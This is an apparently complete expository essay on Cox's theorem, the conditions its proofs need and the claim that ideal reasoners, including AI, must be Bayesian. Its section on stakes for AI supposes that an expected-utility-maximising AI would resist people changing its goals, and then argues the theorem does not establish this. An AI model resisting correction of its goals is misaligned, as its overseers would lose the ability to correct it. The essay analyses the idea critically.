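# Cox's theorem and the claim that ideal agents must be Bayesian

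## What the appeals to Cox's theorem claim

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability. Roughly, if a measure of how believable propositions are meets a few conditions that seem hard to reject, it is ordinary probability, possibly on an unfamiliar scale. The physicist Richard Cox published the argument in 1946, and philosophers and statisticians have argued about its conditions for decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and take the theorem as a reason to think that any ideal reasoner, human or machine, has to be "Bayesian".

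LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, has a two-sentence entry on Cox's theorem. It states that any system for representing plausibilities that satisfies "certain criteria of reasonableness" must be "structurally equivalent to probability theory". The entry presents the theorem, along with the Dutch book argument (an argument about bets, discussed below), as a reason to treat probability as a normative theory of reasoning, a theory of how one ought to reason. The AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work on AI alignment, carries the same text under the title *Cox's Theorem*, credited to Davis, Dixon-Luinenburg and Nesov.

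The page, which Zack_M_Davis created, once described the two arguments together as "what allows us to have confidence in" probability theory. A later edit weakened this to "an argument for" it. The weaker wording seems right, because a good argument can still depend on premises that a reasonable person may reject, and most of the trouble with Cox's theorem lies in its premises. Van Horn (2003), in a guide to the theorem, describes them as qualitative requirements meant to keep a system of reasoning consistent with deductive logic and in line with common sense, and he notes that people have debated them a great deal.

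"Plausibility" here means the degree of belief in a proposition given some information, before anyone assumes that such degrees obey the laws of probability. Plausibilities are "structurally equivalent" to probabilities if some order-preserving change of scale turns one into the other. For example, a forecaster who thinks in odds might put rain at 3 to 1, writing 3 for rain and one third for dry weather. Those numbers do not add up to 1, and the first is too large to be a probability. But a simple rule turns all odds into probabilities (3 to 1 becomes 75%) and preserves their order, so she is using probability on another scale. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, makes the same point with a staircase, which is equally steep whether its pitch is measured in degrees or by the ratio of rise to width. An agent whose internal numbers look nothing like probabilities is therefore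 a counterexample to the theorem only if no such rescaling can turn them into probabilities.

Cox was a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, and the book grew out of his 1946 article in the *American Journal of Physics*. He was partly answering the logician John Venn, who doubted that one set of laws could cover inference from testimony, memory, analogy and long calculation, and reserved the word "probability" for cases that can be defined by frequencies. Cox thought one set of laws could cover them all. He added only two axioms to ordinary logic. The first is that how believable a claim is determines how believable its denial is. The second is that how believable "A and B" is depends only on how believable A is and how believable B is given A.

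Much of the theorem's later following is due to E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis who promoted the idea that probability theory is an extension of logic. His draft textbook, *Probability Theory* (Jaynes 1996), covers "The Cox Theorems" in its second chapter, before sampling or hypothesis testing. Jaynes died in 1998, and the book came out in 2003.

People have used Cox's theorem to support claims of very different strengths. Van Horn, in the LessWrong post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, cites it to argue that Bayesian statistics is the right tool for most of what researchers want to know, namely what they can conclude and with how much certainty. Others have used it to argue that the probability calculus is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. The philosopher Mark Colyvan examined the theorem's logical assumptions in *The philosophical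 significance of Cox's theorem* and concluded that it does not support that thesis. Some go further and claim that an ideal agent maximises expected utility, which concerns how the agent acts as well as what it believes. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing because the word "Bayesian" is used for all of them.

### What "Bayesian" can mean

Suppose the evening forecast gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a woman who is planning a walk believes it.

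If her degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, she is 30% confident that the day will stay dry, and she is no more confident of both rain and wind than of rain. The axioms concern how her degrees of belief at one moment fit together. Probabilism is the claim that everyone's degrees of belief ought to obey them.

In the morning she sees heavy cloud. The night before, she already had a view of how likely rain would be if the morning was cloudy. Conditioning means that this view becomes her degree of belief in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the process in steps. She lowers the probability of every possibility that the new evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The ratios among the remaining possibilities don't change. If she thought drizzle with a cloudy morning was twice as likely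 as a downpour with a cloudy morning, she still does.

Then she has to decide about the umbrella. Getting soaked is bad, and carrying an umbrella through a dry day is a nuisance. If she maximises expected utility, she counts the value of each outcome in proportion to its probability, adds up the results for taking the umbrella and for leaving it, and does whichever comes out higher. (Philosophers like this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with it too.)

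An agent could meet any of these requirements without meeting the others. Her beliefs might obey the probability axioms in the evening and again the next morning, but her confidence in some claim might drop overnight without any new evidence. That violates conditioning but not probabilism. Or she might believe and learn exactly as a Bayesian should, but compare options only by their worst possible outcomes, ignoring how likely those outcomes are. In that case she isn't maximising expected utility.

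According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most Bayesians take probabilism and conditioning as their two core norms. Conditioning faces a difficulty that someone who cares only about probabilism can ignore. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rightly rose, but he had gathered no new evidence, and on the usual reading of conditioning, degrees of belief may not change without new evidence. Philosophers have offered repairs, so the difficulty is hardly fatal.

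Probabilism and conditioning together also allow people to respond to the same evidence in very different ways. If two people start from different degrees of belief, seeing a hundred black ravens can make one more confident that the next will be black and the other less confident, even though both follow the two norms.

Cox's axioms bear directly on probabilism, but less clearly on conditioning. Every plausibility in Cox's system is relative to some evidence, so the system assigns a plausibility to rain given cloud. Whether someone must adopt that plausibility on seeing clouds is a separate question. A defender can reply that the plausibility of rain on some evidence simply *is* how strongly one should believe in rain when that evidence is all one has. This reading is natural and does yield conditioning, but the theorem alone does not. The axioms do not address expected utility, since they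 involve no outcomes, preferences or choices.

### Bets and accuracy

Cox's theorem is one of several arguments for probabilism, and the others rest on different premises. The best known uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the walker is 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain, and will pay for a bet in proportion to her confidence. She then pays $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if it rains, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it doesn't. She has spent $105 and will get back $100 whatever the weather, so she loses $5. (The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Betting prices that break the probability axioms always permit such a set of bets. The mathematicians Lehman and Kemeny independently proved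 a converse in 1955, which is roughly that prices obeying the axioms never do. The converse matters because if everyone were open to a sure loss, avoiding one would be no reason to obey the axioms.

The walker is open to a sure loss, but she loses nothing unless someone offers her both tickets and she buys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that she can refuse to bet, and that she would be sure to gain $5 if a bookmaker bought both tickets from her instead. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this into a mock "Czech Book" argument for breaking the axioms. He also showed how to block it by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, since an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms would then take the sure gain too. Even with that assumption, the prospect of losing money is a practical reason to change one's beliefs, and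 it is not obviously relevant to whether they are good *as beliefs*. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) locates the difficulty in the link that such arguments need between what an agent believes and what she prefers.

Accuracy arguments, which the philosopher James M. Joyce introduced in 1998, try to avoid appealing to money. They treat a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and score it by its distance from that value. The Brier score, a popular measure, adds up the squared distances. The careless walker's degrees of belief were 0.75 for rain and 0.30 for no rain, so her total error is 0.1525 if it rains and 1.0525 if it stays dry. If she had held 0.725 and 0.275 instead, which sum to 1, her error would have been 0.15125 in the rain and 1.05125 in the dry. The improvement is tiny, but it occurs in both cases, so she could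 have known in advance that she was further from the truth than necessary. The general theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), covers every continuous measure on which each set of probabilities has the best expected score when that expectation is calculated using the set itself. On any such measure, degrees of belief that break the axioms are further from the truth, in every possible case, than some particular set that obeys them, while no set that obeys the axioms is further from the truth than another set in every case.

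The accuracy argument is weakest in its choice of measure. The philosopher Ben Levinstein pointed out that how much a question matters can depend on how the world turns out. For example, someone's wellbeing may matter far more to me if I meet and fall in love with them than if we never meet. If the measure reflects this, the accuracy argument fails.

Cox sets conditions on how plausibilities must fit together and derives the probability rules from them by algebra, without using bets, losses, or a score for accuracy. This appeals to people who don't want to rest a theory of belief on gambling or on a contestable way of measuring error. But the theorem attaches no penalty to breaking its conditions. Unlike the careless walker, who loses $5, a person who rejects one of Cox's axioms learns from the theorem only that her system may not be probability. Anyone who wants to persuade her has to defend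 the axiom itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, has claimed that breaking Cox's conditions also exposes an agent to a Dutch book. That would supply a penalty, but the claim needs a separate argument.

### What is at stake for AI

If every ideal reasoner maximised expected utility, we could predict a good deal about an advanced AI system before anyone had built it, without knowing anything about its design. It would trade outcomes off against one another at consistent rates. It would spend effort on gathering information when the information might improve its choices. It would usually count a change to its own goals as a loss, because a future self with different goals would act worse as judged by its current ones, and so it would have some reason to stop people from making the change. This last prediction is the alarming one, and it largely explains why people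 worried about AI are interested in Cox's theorem.

Cox's theorem is not enough to support the prediction, though. Expected utility depends on other theorems, such as the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The axioms of those theorems concern preferences, so a person can accept all of Cox's conditions and reject some of these axioms. Probabilism, as philosophers often understand it, also requires an ideal agent to have complete confidence in every logical truth. But no procedure settles in general whether a given sentence is a logical truth, so no computer can be certain of all the logical truths and of nothing else. An advanced machine may come closer to the ideal than people do, but it is unclear how much of the prediction would hold for a machine that still falls short.

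Even an ideal reasoner in Cox's sense need not be the kind of agent the prediction describes. A weather station that computed flawless probabilities for every question it was asked, but had no preferences, would satisfy his axioms.

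## What the theorem assumes and how its proof works

Cox's two axioms, about denials and about "A and B", are not enough to prove his theorem. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern granted that if they were enough, and if belief comes in real numbers, the theorem would be a very compelling argument for probability. But a proof also needs conditions on the numbers themselves, and people who cite the theorem tend to leave these out. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, lists three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system reduces to classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. These three are not enough to derive probability, because they can all be satisfied by a rule that makes "A and B" exactly as believable as the less believable of its parts, and no rescaling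 turns that rule into probability.

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, spelled out every condition of one version. He writes A|X for the plausibility of a proposition A given a state of information X, which is everything the reasoner has to go on, including hints that settle nothing. In a slightly different order, his conditions are these:

1. A|X is a single real number. No plausibility exceeds a top value T, the plausibility of a known truth.
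2. Plausibilities respect propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Equivalent propositions have equal plausibility, a tautology such as "rain or no rain" has plausibility T, and adding B and then C to one's information amounts to adding "B and C". Adding A to consistent information leaves it consistent unless not-A was already certain.
3. Some non-increasing function S gives the plausibility of not-A from that of A, so that (not-A)|X = S(A|X). Known falsehoods have the bottom value, S(T).
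4. Some continuous function F gives the plausibility of "A and B" from that of A given B and that of B, so that (A and B)|X = F(A|B and X, B|X). Above the bottom value, F is strictly increasing in both arguments.
5. The values in use are dense. For any three numbers between bottom and top, there are a state of information X and propositions A, B and C such that A|X, B|A and X, and C|A and B and X come as close to those numbers as one likes.

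### What the conditions rule out

Van Horn thinks the use of a single number is arguably the main difference between Bayesians and others who study plausible reasoning. If every plausibility is one number, a reasoner can always compare two propositions, however unrelated. She must find rain tomorrow more believable than life around Sirius, less believable, or equally believable. Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, wanted two numbers for each proposition, a degree of belief and a degree of doubt, because a low degree of belief doesn't show whether someone has evidence against a claim or no evidence at all.

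Shafer's example was whether there is life around Sirius, which most people know nothing about. If they divide their belief evenly between life and no life, life gets 1/2. But they could also list three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. An even division now gives life 1/3, although they have learned nothing. Van Horn replies that the longer list contains information the shorter one lacks, namely that life needs planets, since it has no entry for life without planets. On this view, the two numbers don't conflict because they reflect different information. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open which list an ignorant person should start from. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have many ways to represent ignorance and don't widely agree on which is right.

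The negation condition is part of the same dispute. In Shafer's theory, a person ignorant about Sirius can assign 0 both to the claim that there is life there and to its denial. She also assigns 0 to a claim she knows to be false, but assigns the maximum to its denial. The two claims have the same number and their denials have different ones, so no function S exists. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work on a rival approach called possibility theory, also use a pair of numbers and think that the uncertainty of a claim is only weakly linked to that of its denial. The requirement that S be non-increasing is much less controversial. It means only that someone who becomes more confident of rain does not also become more confident of no rain.

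The logical condition excludes anyone who finds a claim more believable in one wording than in another. Van Horn requires the two wordings to be equally believable only where a truth table can show that they are equivalent. This demands less than knowing every logical truth, but it is still a heavy demand on a real reasoner, since a truth table for 100 propositions has 2 to the power 100 rows. The condition also limits the theorem to claims that are either true or false. "Jim is over six feet tall" qualifies, but "Jim is tall" may not, because it seems only somewhat true if Jim is five feet eleven. Van Horn suggests replacing such a claim with one that is definitely true or false, like "Mary said that Jim is tall". That works for some purposes, but not for a person who wants to reason about tallness itself. Colyvan's objection applies here too. Terenin and Draper write in their survey of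 the theorem's versions, *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), that the theorem needs the law of excluded middle and can fail for reasoning in a logic without it.

The theorem assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. The plausibilities of A and B on their own are not enough, as a coin toss shows. Heads and tails are equally plausible, but for the same toss "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible. Van Horn considers every combination of four candidate inputs: the plausibility of each proposition alone, and of each given the other. The fifteen combinations reduce to nine because "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and he eliminates five of those with examples like the coin. He admits that there is "no completely compelling reason" to choose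 any particular one of the remaining four. He takes the simplest, because the other three only add further inputs to the same two. Jaynes had a more intuitive argument for the same choice. For "A and B" to be true, B has to be true, and then A has to be true given B, but if B is false, A no longer matters.

F must also be strictly increasing, which excludes the rule of giving "A and B" the smaller of two plausibilities, that of B and that of A given B. Under this rule, if B has plausibility 0.3, raising A given B from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves "A and B" at 0.3. The rule is continuous and associative (grouping makes no difference to it), and Halpern reports that Dubois and Prade built a finite example in which it satisfies both of Cox's axioms, with S(x) = 1 − x. But it is not probability on another scale. If B and A given B both have plausibility 0.5, then "A and B" has 0.5 as well. If a rescaling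 turned 0.5 into a probability p, the product rule would require p = p × p, which is true only of 0 and 1, the values for known falsehoods and known truths. Many people feel that "A and B" *should* become more believable when A does, but Van Horn, whose theorem is false without this requirement, notes that others disagree.

Halpern objects most to the density assumption. If a system concerns only finitely many propositions, and each has one fixed plausibility given each of the others, then only finitely many values occur, with gaps between them. Many problems that interest AI researchers are finite in this way. The assumption also rules out a scale with only a few steps, such as "impossible, unlikely, even, likely, certain". Van Horn replies that a logic should work for any subject, and that rules good for only one problem would be of little value. He adds that the reasoner's information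 can vary continuously even within a single problem. For example, the plausibility that a particular radioactive atom will decay within the hour depends on its half-life, which could have any value in a continuous range until someone measures it. (He owes the general point to Paul Snow, who had defended Cox against Halpern.) The reply is good if one wants a single pair of functions S and F for every state of information, but it won't persuade someone who only wants to know whether her own small system is sound.

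### An example in odds

The forecaster who thinks in odds satisfies these conditions with functions that look nothing like the usual rules of probability. If her odds on rain are o, her odds on no rain are 1/o, so S(o) = 1/o. If her odds on B are b and her odds on A given B are a, her odds on "A and B" are

F(a, b) = ab / (1 + a + b).

If B is an even bet, and A is an even bet given B, then a and b are both 1, and F(1, 1) = 1/3. Odds of 1/3, or 1 to 3, correspond to a probability of 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2. If a third proposition is also an even bet given the first two, she gets F(1, 1/3) = 1/7, which corresponds to a probability of 1/8. Using F is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, though she has never used the multiplication rule itself and might not recognise it.

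Odds break one condition as stated, because a certainty has infinite odds and so there is no top value T. Van Horn first maps such scales into a finite range with a function that preserves order. He suggests the arctangent, which takes even odds to about 0.79 and approaches about 1.57 as the odds grow. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds also works, and gives probabilities directly. The proof has to show that a function that gives probabilities exists for every system that meets the conditions, including systems whose S and F nobody has written down.

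### The proof

Take three propositions, A, B and C. Let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both. A reasoner can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by first joining B to C, which gives F(y, z), and then adding A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or she can first join A to B, taking C as given, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Grouping does not change the meaning of "and", so by the logical condition the two results are equal:

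F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

So F is associative, as addition and multiplication are, but so far only for triples of values that some propositions actually have. Between those values F is almost unconstrained, and Halpern's finite counterexample depends on this. The density assumption ensures that every triple in the range has attained triples arbitrarily close to it. Since F is continuous and the equation holds at those attained triples, it holds at every triple in the range.

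The proof next uses a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél. If a function F of this kind is continuous, strictly increasing and associative on an interval, then it is addition on another scale. That is, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y).

It is surprising that associativity should be so powerful, but one can see roughly why. Choose some plausibility a between bottom and top and label it 1. Combine it with itself and label the result, F(a, a), 2. Combine that with a again and label the result 3, and so on. Because grouping does not matter, combining the value labelled 2 with the value labelled 3 gives the value labelled 5. Strict increase keeps the labels distinct. Continuity supplies the values in between, such as the one that gives a when combined with itself, and its label is 1/2. Eventually every plausibility above the bottom has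 a label, and F just adds the labels. These labels run backwards, with less believable propositions getting higher ones, so let w be 1/2 raised to the power of the label. Adding labels now becomes multiplying values of w, and more believable propositions get higher values:

w(A and B|X) = w(A|B and X) × w(B|X).

This is the product rule. Certainty must get a w of 1, because conjoining a tautology with a proposition leaves the proposition's plausibility unchanged, and only multiplying by 1 leaves every number unchanged. The lowest plausibility must get a w of 0. If it got 0.04, density would still guarantee two propositions, one with a w near 0.1 and the other with a w near 0.1 given the first. Their conjunction would have a w of about 0.01, which is below the supposed minimum.

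Van Horn calls the values of w "proto-probabilities". They multiply correctly, but the values of a proposition and its denial need not add up to 1. For example, dividing the forecaster's odds by one plus the odds gives a scale that multiplies correctly, but so does the square of that scale, because the product of two squares is the square of the product. On the squared scale, rain at 3 to 1 gets 9/16 and no rain gets 1/16, which add up to 10/16.

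To correct this, Van Horn raises w to a power r. S is continuous and falls from the top value to the bottom one, so there is exactly one value at which a proposition and its denial are equally plausible. He chooses r so that w^r equals 1/2 there. On the forecaster's squared scale, even odds have a w of 1/4, so r is 1/2, and taking the square root recovers the probabilities. If the scale consisted of square roots of probabilities, r would be 2.

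Let p be w raised to this power, and let s be the negation rule on the new scale. We still need to show that s(x) = 1 − x. We know that s(1/2) = 1/2, and that s(s(x)) = x because denying a proposition twice gives it back. Many curves have both properties, but we can single out the right one because a reasoner can work out the plausibility of "B and not A" in two ways.

Let y be the value of B, and x the value of "A and B". By the product rule, A given B has the value x/y, so not-A given B has s(x/y), and "B and not A" has y × s(x/y). For the second way, start from "not both A and B", which has the value s(x). If B is false then A and B are not both true, so "not B" given "not both" has s(y)/s(x). Hence B given "not both" has s(s(y)/s(x)). And if B is true but not both are, then A is false, so multiplying gives "B and not A" again. The two routes must agree:

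y × s(x/y) = s(x) × s(s(y)/s(x)).

Suppose someone's negation rule s takes 0.5 to 0.5 but takes 0.25 to 0.7, where probability would give 0.75. Double negation then requires s to take 0.7 to 0.25. Let B have plausibility 0.5 and "A and B" have 0.25. Then A given B has 0.5, so "B and not A" has 0.5 × s(0.5) = 0.25. The same plausibility can also be calculated from "not both A and B", which has s(0.25) = 0.7. Given "not both", "not B" has 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Because s is decreasing, B given "not both" has less than s(0.7) = 0.25, so "B and not A" has less than 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which contradicts the first result. Jeff Paris, a logician whose proof Van Horn partly follows, showed that s(x) = 1 − x is the only rule that meets the other requirements and never leads to such a contradiction. This step again needs density and continuity, to extend the equation from attained values to the whole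 range.

A rule for "or" follows, because "A or B" is the denial of "neither A nor B". So p obeys the ordinary rules of probability for any finite number of propositions. It loses no information, since one can always convert back. The conditions are consistent, because ordinary probability satisfies them.

### How other versions differ

Cox's 1946 article does not assume density. It requires F and S to be twice differentiable, and Halpern remarks that Cox never collected his assumptions in one place. Halpern at first accused Cox of overlooking the gap between the values that propositions attain and all values. Snow pointed out that Cox had seen the gap and had assumed that F is associative for all numbers. Halpern accepted the correction but thought this assumption made the theorem less attractive. If F is associative everywhere and smooth enough, it is multiplication on another scale whether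 or not it has anything to do with belief, so Cox had assumed a large part of his conclusion. He also needed an equation for negation, equivalent to the one above, to hold for all numbers. This version of the theorem applies to finite systems, but it is hard to justify requiring F to be associative and smooth at values that no proposition has.

Paris's 1994 version was the only correct and rigorous one that Halpern knew of. It fixes the lowest and highest plausibilities at 0 and 1 and assumes density within a single domain of propositions, which must therefore be infinite. Terenin and Draper complain that it does not apply even to a roll of two fair dice, which has 36 outcomes, so every plausibility is a ratio of whole numbers no greater than 36 and none lies between 35/36 and 1. They make the same complaint about Van Horn's version, but it seems hasty there because his density assumption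 covers all the states of information that the system can handle. The dice can be one case among many, as long as the same S and F apply to the others. Halpern proves a similar result for a family of finite domains that share S and F, and he thinks this reading fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. He still objects that this version needs a form of density, which rules out a scale of belief with only finitely many steps.

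Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin tried to avoid assuming density in finite domains. Their version assumes, roughly, that one can divide a possibility into finer ones without disturbing the rest of the system, and that independent pieces of information do not affect each other. They also replace the negation condition with the requirement that, if A and B exclude each other, the plausibility of "A or B" is a strictly increasing function of the plausibilities of A and B. Terenin and Draper find Arnborg and Sjödin's assumptions similar to density but more natural in some settings.

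Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, assume neither continuity nor density, and their proof of the product rule takes a few lines. They assign a "plausible value" to unknown numbers as well as to propositions, and treat a proposition as an unknown number that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Their main axiom, strong rescaling, says that converting a number to different units converts its plausible value in the same way. If the plausible value of tomorrow's temperature is 20 in Celsius, it must be 68 in Fahrenheit. The proof can be illustrated with a ticket that pays an unknown sum if C is true and nothing otherwise. By a version of Cox's axiom about "and", the ticket's plausible value depends on the sum only through the sum's plausible value given C. We can therefore replace the unknown sum with a fixed one, say $10, that has the same plausible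 value given C. By strong rescaling, the plausible value of a ticket that pays $10 if C is true is ten times the plausibility of C, which gives the product rule.

The argument is valid and covers finite systems, but strong rescaling assumes a good deal. Not-A is 1 minus A, so the axiom makes the plausibility of not-A equal to 1 minus that of A. Odds violate this rule, since if the odds of rain were 3, the odds of no rain would have to be −2. The theorem in this form shows that if plausibilities behave like averages in one respect, they also obey the rest of the probability rules. It cannot show that someone who uses odds, or any other unfamiliar scale, is really using probability. Terenin and Draper say that strong rescaling makes the theorem trivial to prove. Dupré and Tipler also call their proof trivial, but they consider that a merit.

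Others have stopped defending Cox's axioms and looked for another way to justify the rules of probability. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, derives the sum and product rules as the only consistent way, up to a change of scale, to represent "and" and "or" with numbers.

### Starting values, learning and preferences

The theorem constrains how an agent's probabilities fit together but does not determine the starting values, or priors. Two forecasters can satisfy every condition on Van Horn's list while one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 1% and the other 99%. Van Horn calls the choice of priors "a separate issue" and notes that Jaynes used other principles to settle it. One is maximum entropy, which roughly means choosing the most spread-out probabilities that fit what one knows. The other requires probabilities to stay the same under any change to the problem that leaves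 one's information the same. This second method can allow several answers, or none. None of the versions above determines priors either, though Van Horn's 2017 theorem, which starts from different requirements, does determine some values.

The theorem also contains no rule for changing one's beliefs over time, though it is easy to think otherwise, because Bayes's theorem follows from the product rule in two lines. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) has the standard derivation. The probability of "A and B" given C equals P(A|C) × P(B|A and C). Since the order of A and B makes no difference, it also equals P(B|C) × P(A|B and C). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(B|C) gives

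P(A|B and C) = P(B|A and C) × P(A|C) / P(B|C).

The paper then presents this as the only consistent way to assign degrees of belief "when evidence is updated". But the equation relates four numbers that a person holds at the same time. Suppose that in the evening the walker assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain, 0.5 to a cloudy morning, and 0.6 to a cloudy morning if it is going to rain. By Bayes's theorem, her probability of rain given a cloudy morning must be 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 0.84. In the morning she sees clouds, and is 0.6 confident of rain and 0.4 confident that it will stay dry. Her evening beliefs satisfy all of Cox's conditions, and her morning beliefs may too. Her morning confidence in rain looks odd only when compared with the 0.84 from the evening, and none of Cox's conditions requires the two to match.

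If plausibility is interpreted in the way that yields conditioning, her degree of belief should be 0.84 when her morning information is the evening's plus the clouds. But she may have forgotten some of what she knew, or come to distrust it overnight, and the theorem has no condition about which state of information a reasoner moves into. The closest condition is the requirement about adding B and then C, which ensures that a person who does learn by conditioning ends up with the same beliefs whether she hears about the clouds or the wind first.

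Preferences don't appear in any version of the theorem either, but they do come up in Van Horn's defence of using a single number. He argues partly on practical grounds that theories with two numbers are more complicated and lack the simple, widely used rule of maximising expected utility. That is a reasonable consideration when choosing a theory of belief. But anyone who accepts the single number for that reason can't then cite the theorem as support for maximising expected utility, because they already relied on the value of that rule to accept the theorem's first condition.

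## Jaynes's reasoning robot

Most appeals to Cox's theorem in writing about AI go back to Jaynes's textbook. Jaynes opens it with a policeman who sees a masked man crawl out of the broken window of a jewellery shop with a bag of jewellery. The policeman at once concludes that the man is dishonest. He hasn't proved it, because the man could be the owner, coming home from a masquerade without his key and protecting his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. But the conclusion is almost as convincing as a proof, and Jaynes wanted to know which rules lead to it.

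To find rules for plausible reasoning, Jaynes designs an imaginary robot that reasons about propositions that are either true or false. He is interested in how one ought to reason, and he uses a robot to avoid arguments about how human brains actually work. He calls his requirements "desiderata" rather than axioms because they set goals for a design and don't assert that anything is true, so a reader who dislikes the robot's reasoning is free to design a different one.

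The robot has no aims. Jaynes notes that people judge a proposition in many ways besides its plausibility, such as whether it is desirable or amusing, and he leaves these judgments out of the robot's reasoning. He thought computers were safer than people for certain tasks, partly because they don't pursue hidden motives opposed to ours.

### The desiderata

Jaynes asks for the following:

- I: Degrees of plausibility are real numbers.
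- II: The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
- IIIa: If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result.
- IIIb: The robot takes into account all the relevant evidence it has.
- IIIc: The robot represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities.

Desideratum II is much vaguer than the others, and Jaynes settles its meaning as he goes along. In his first chapter, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, "A and B" must not become *less* plausible. In the second chapter, he requires "A and B" to become strictly more plausible, unless B is impossible given A. Setting the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of the plausibilities of A and of B given A satisfies the first version but not the second.

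Desideratum IIIb supplies a rule for changing beliefs, which Cox's theorem lacks. Jaynes requires the robot to revise its plausibilities whenever it receives new evidence, and to use all the evidence it has. If it knew C and now learns B, its information is "B and C", so its plausibility for A must now be that of A given B and C. Jaynes thus built this way of updating, called conditioning, into the robot's design.

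### From the desiderata to the rules

Jaynes first argues that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. He then applies IIIa to three propositions joined in different orders and derives the product rule by Cox's proof. He gets the sum rule by applying IIIa again, this time to propositions and their denials.

Jaynes assumes that his functions are differentiable, and considers this harmless. If the equations had led to functions without derivatives, he writes, he would have rejected the whole theory as contrary to common sense. He also cites a book by Aczél for a proof of the sum rule without this assumption. Van Horn, in his *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory* (2004), reports that he found nothing like it in that book, though Paris had proved a similar result.

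The rules account for the policeman's conclusion. Suppose one man in a thousand on that street at night is a thief, a thief has a 20% chance of being seen like this, and an honest man has one chance in a million. Then the probability that the man is a thief is about 99.5%. If an honest man's chance were one in a hundred, the probability would drop to about 2%. Jaynes makes the same point without numbers by noting that if this happened several times a night and the men always turned out to be innocent, policemen would soon learn to ignore them.

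The product and sum rules don't supply starting values, so Jaynes gets them from IIIc. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of n propositions is true and has no reason to prefer any of them. If the labels of the first two are swapped, the robot's knowledge stays the same, so the proposition now labelled 1 must get the value that the other one had under that label. The two must therefore have equal values. The same argument works for every other pair, so each proposition gets 1/n. If an urn holds ten balls and three are black, the robot gives 3/10 to drawing a black one.

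Jaynes thinks this also shows that his rules are unique. The robot's information fixes the probability at 1/n whatever scale its memory uses for plausibilities, as long as the scale preserves their order. Changing the scale may seem to give infinitely many sets of rules, but an outside observer couldn't tell them apart. He concludes that there is "only one consistent set of rules" for the robot, and that anyone who reaches a different conclusion from the same information is violating one of the desiderata.

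Jaynes's claim about other people goes further than his argument. The swap works only when we have the same information about each possibility, and Jaynes describes the general problem of turning information into numbers as open-ended. Until someone solves it, two people with the same complicated information could disagree, and no one could show which desideratum either had broken.

### One real number

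Jaynes's first reason for using a single number is that the robot's physical brain has to store each plausibility as a definite quantity, such as a voltage or a binary number. But a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. It could store Shafer's degrees of belief and doubt, or just a list of which propositions are more plausible than others. A binary number of fixed length also has only finitely many values, whereas the proof needs plausibilities to fill the whole range.

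His second reason is that comparative theories, which rank propositions without numbers, lead to the same final results. People tried them in the hope of something simpler or more general, he writes. He leaves the details to Appendix A, which has a section on "holdouts against universal comparability", who deny that a reasoner must be able to rank every pair of propositions. But a theory that allows unranked pairs does give a different result, because assigning every proposition a real number makes every pair comparable.

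Jaynes invites others to develop "multidimensional theories" of mental activity, and thinks a successful one might be extremely important. But the extra dimensions he mentions are judgements like desirability and moral rightness, not a second measure of the evidence for a claim, so he concedes little to Shafer here.

A better defence of the single number is that the robot's other numbers show how much it has left to learn. This answers the common complaint that a single number can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance. For example, the robot might give 1/2 both to heads on a coin it knows to be fair and to drawing a white ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. If it finds every proportion equally plausible, seeing one white ball would raise the plausibility of a second to 2/3, whereas seeing one head would leave the plausibility of another at 1/2.

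This answers the charge that single numbers lose information, but not the objection of someone who refuses to compare how plausible it is that a white ball will be drawn with how plausible it is that it will rain tomorrow. Jaynes wrote that his job was to investigate whether a robot *could* use single numbers without contradiction. A robot can do this, but that doesn't establish whether every good reasoner has to.

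### What "A and B" depends on

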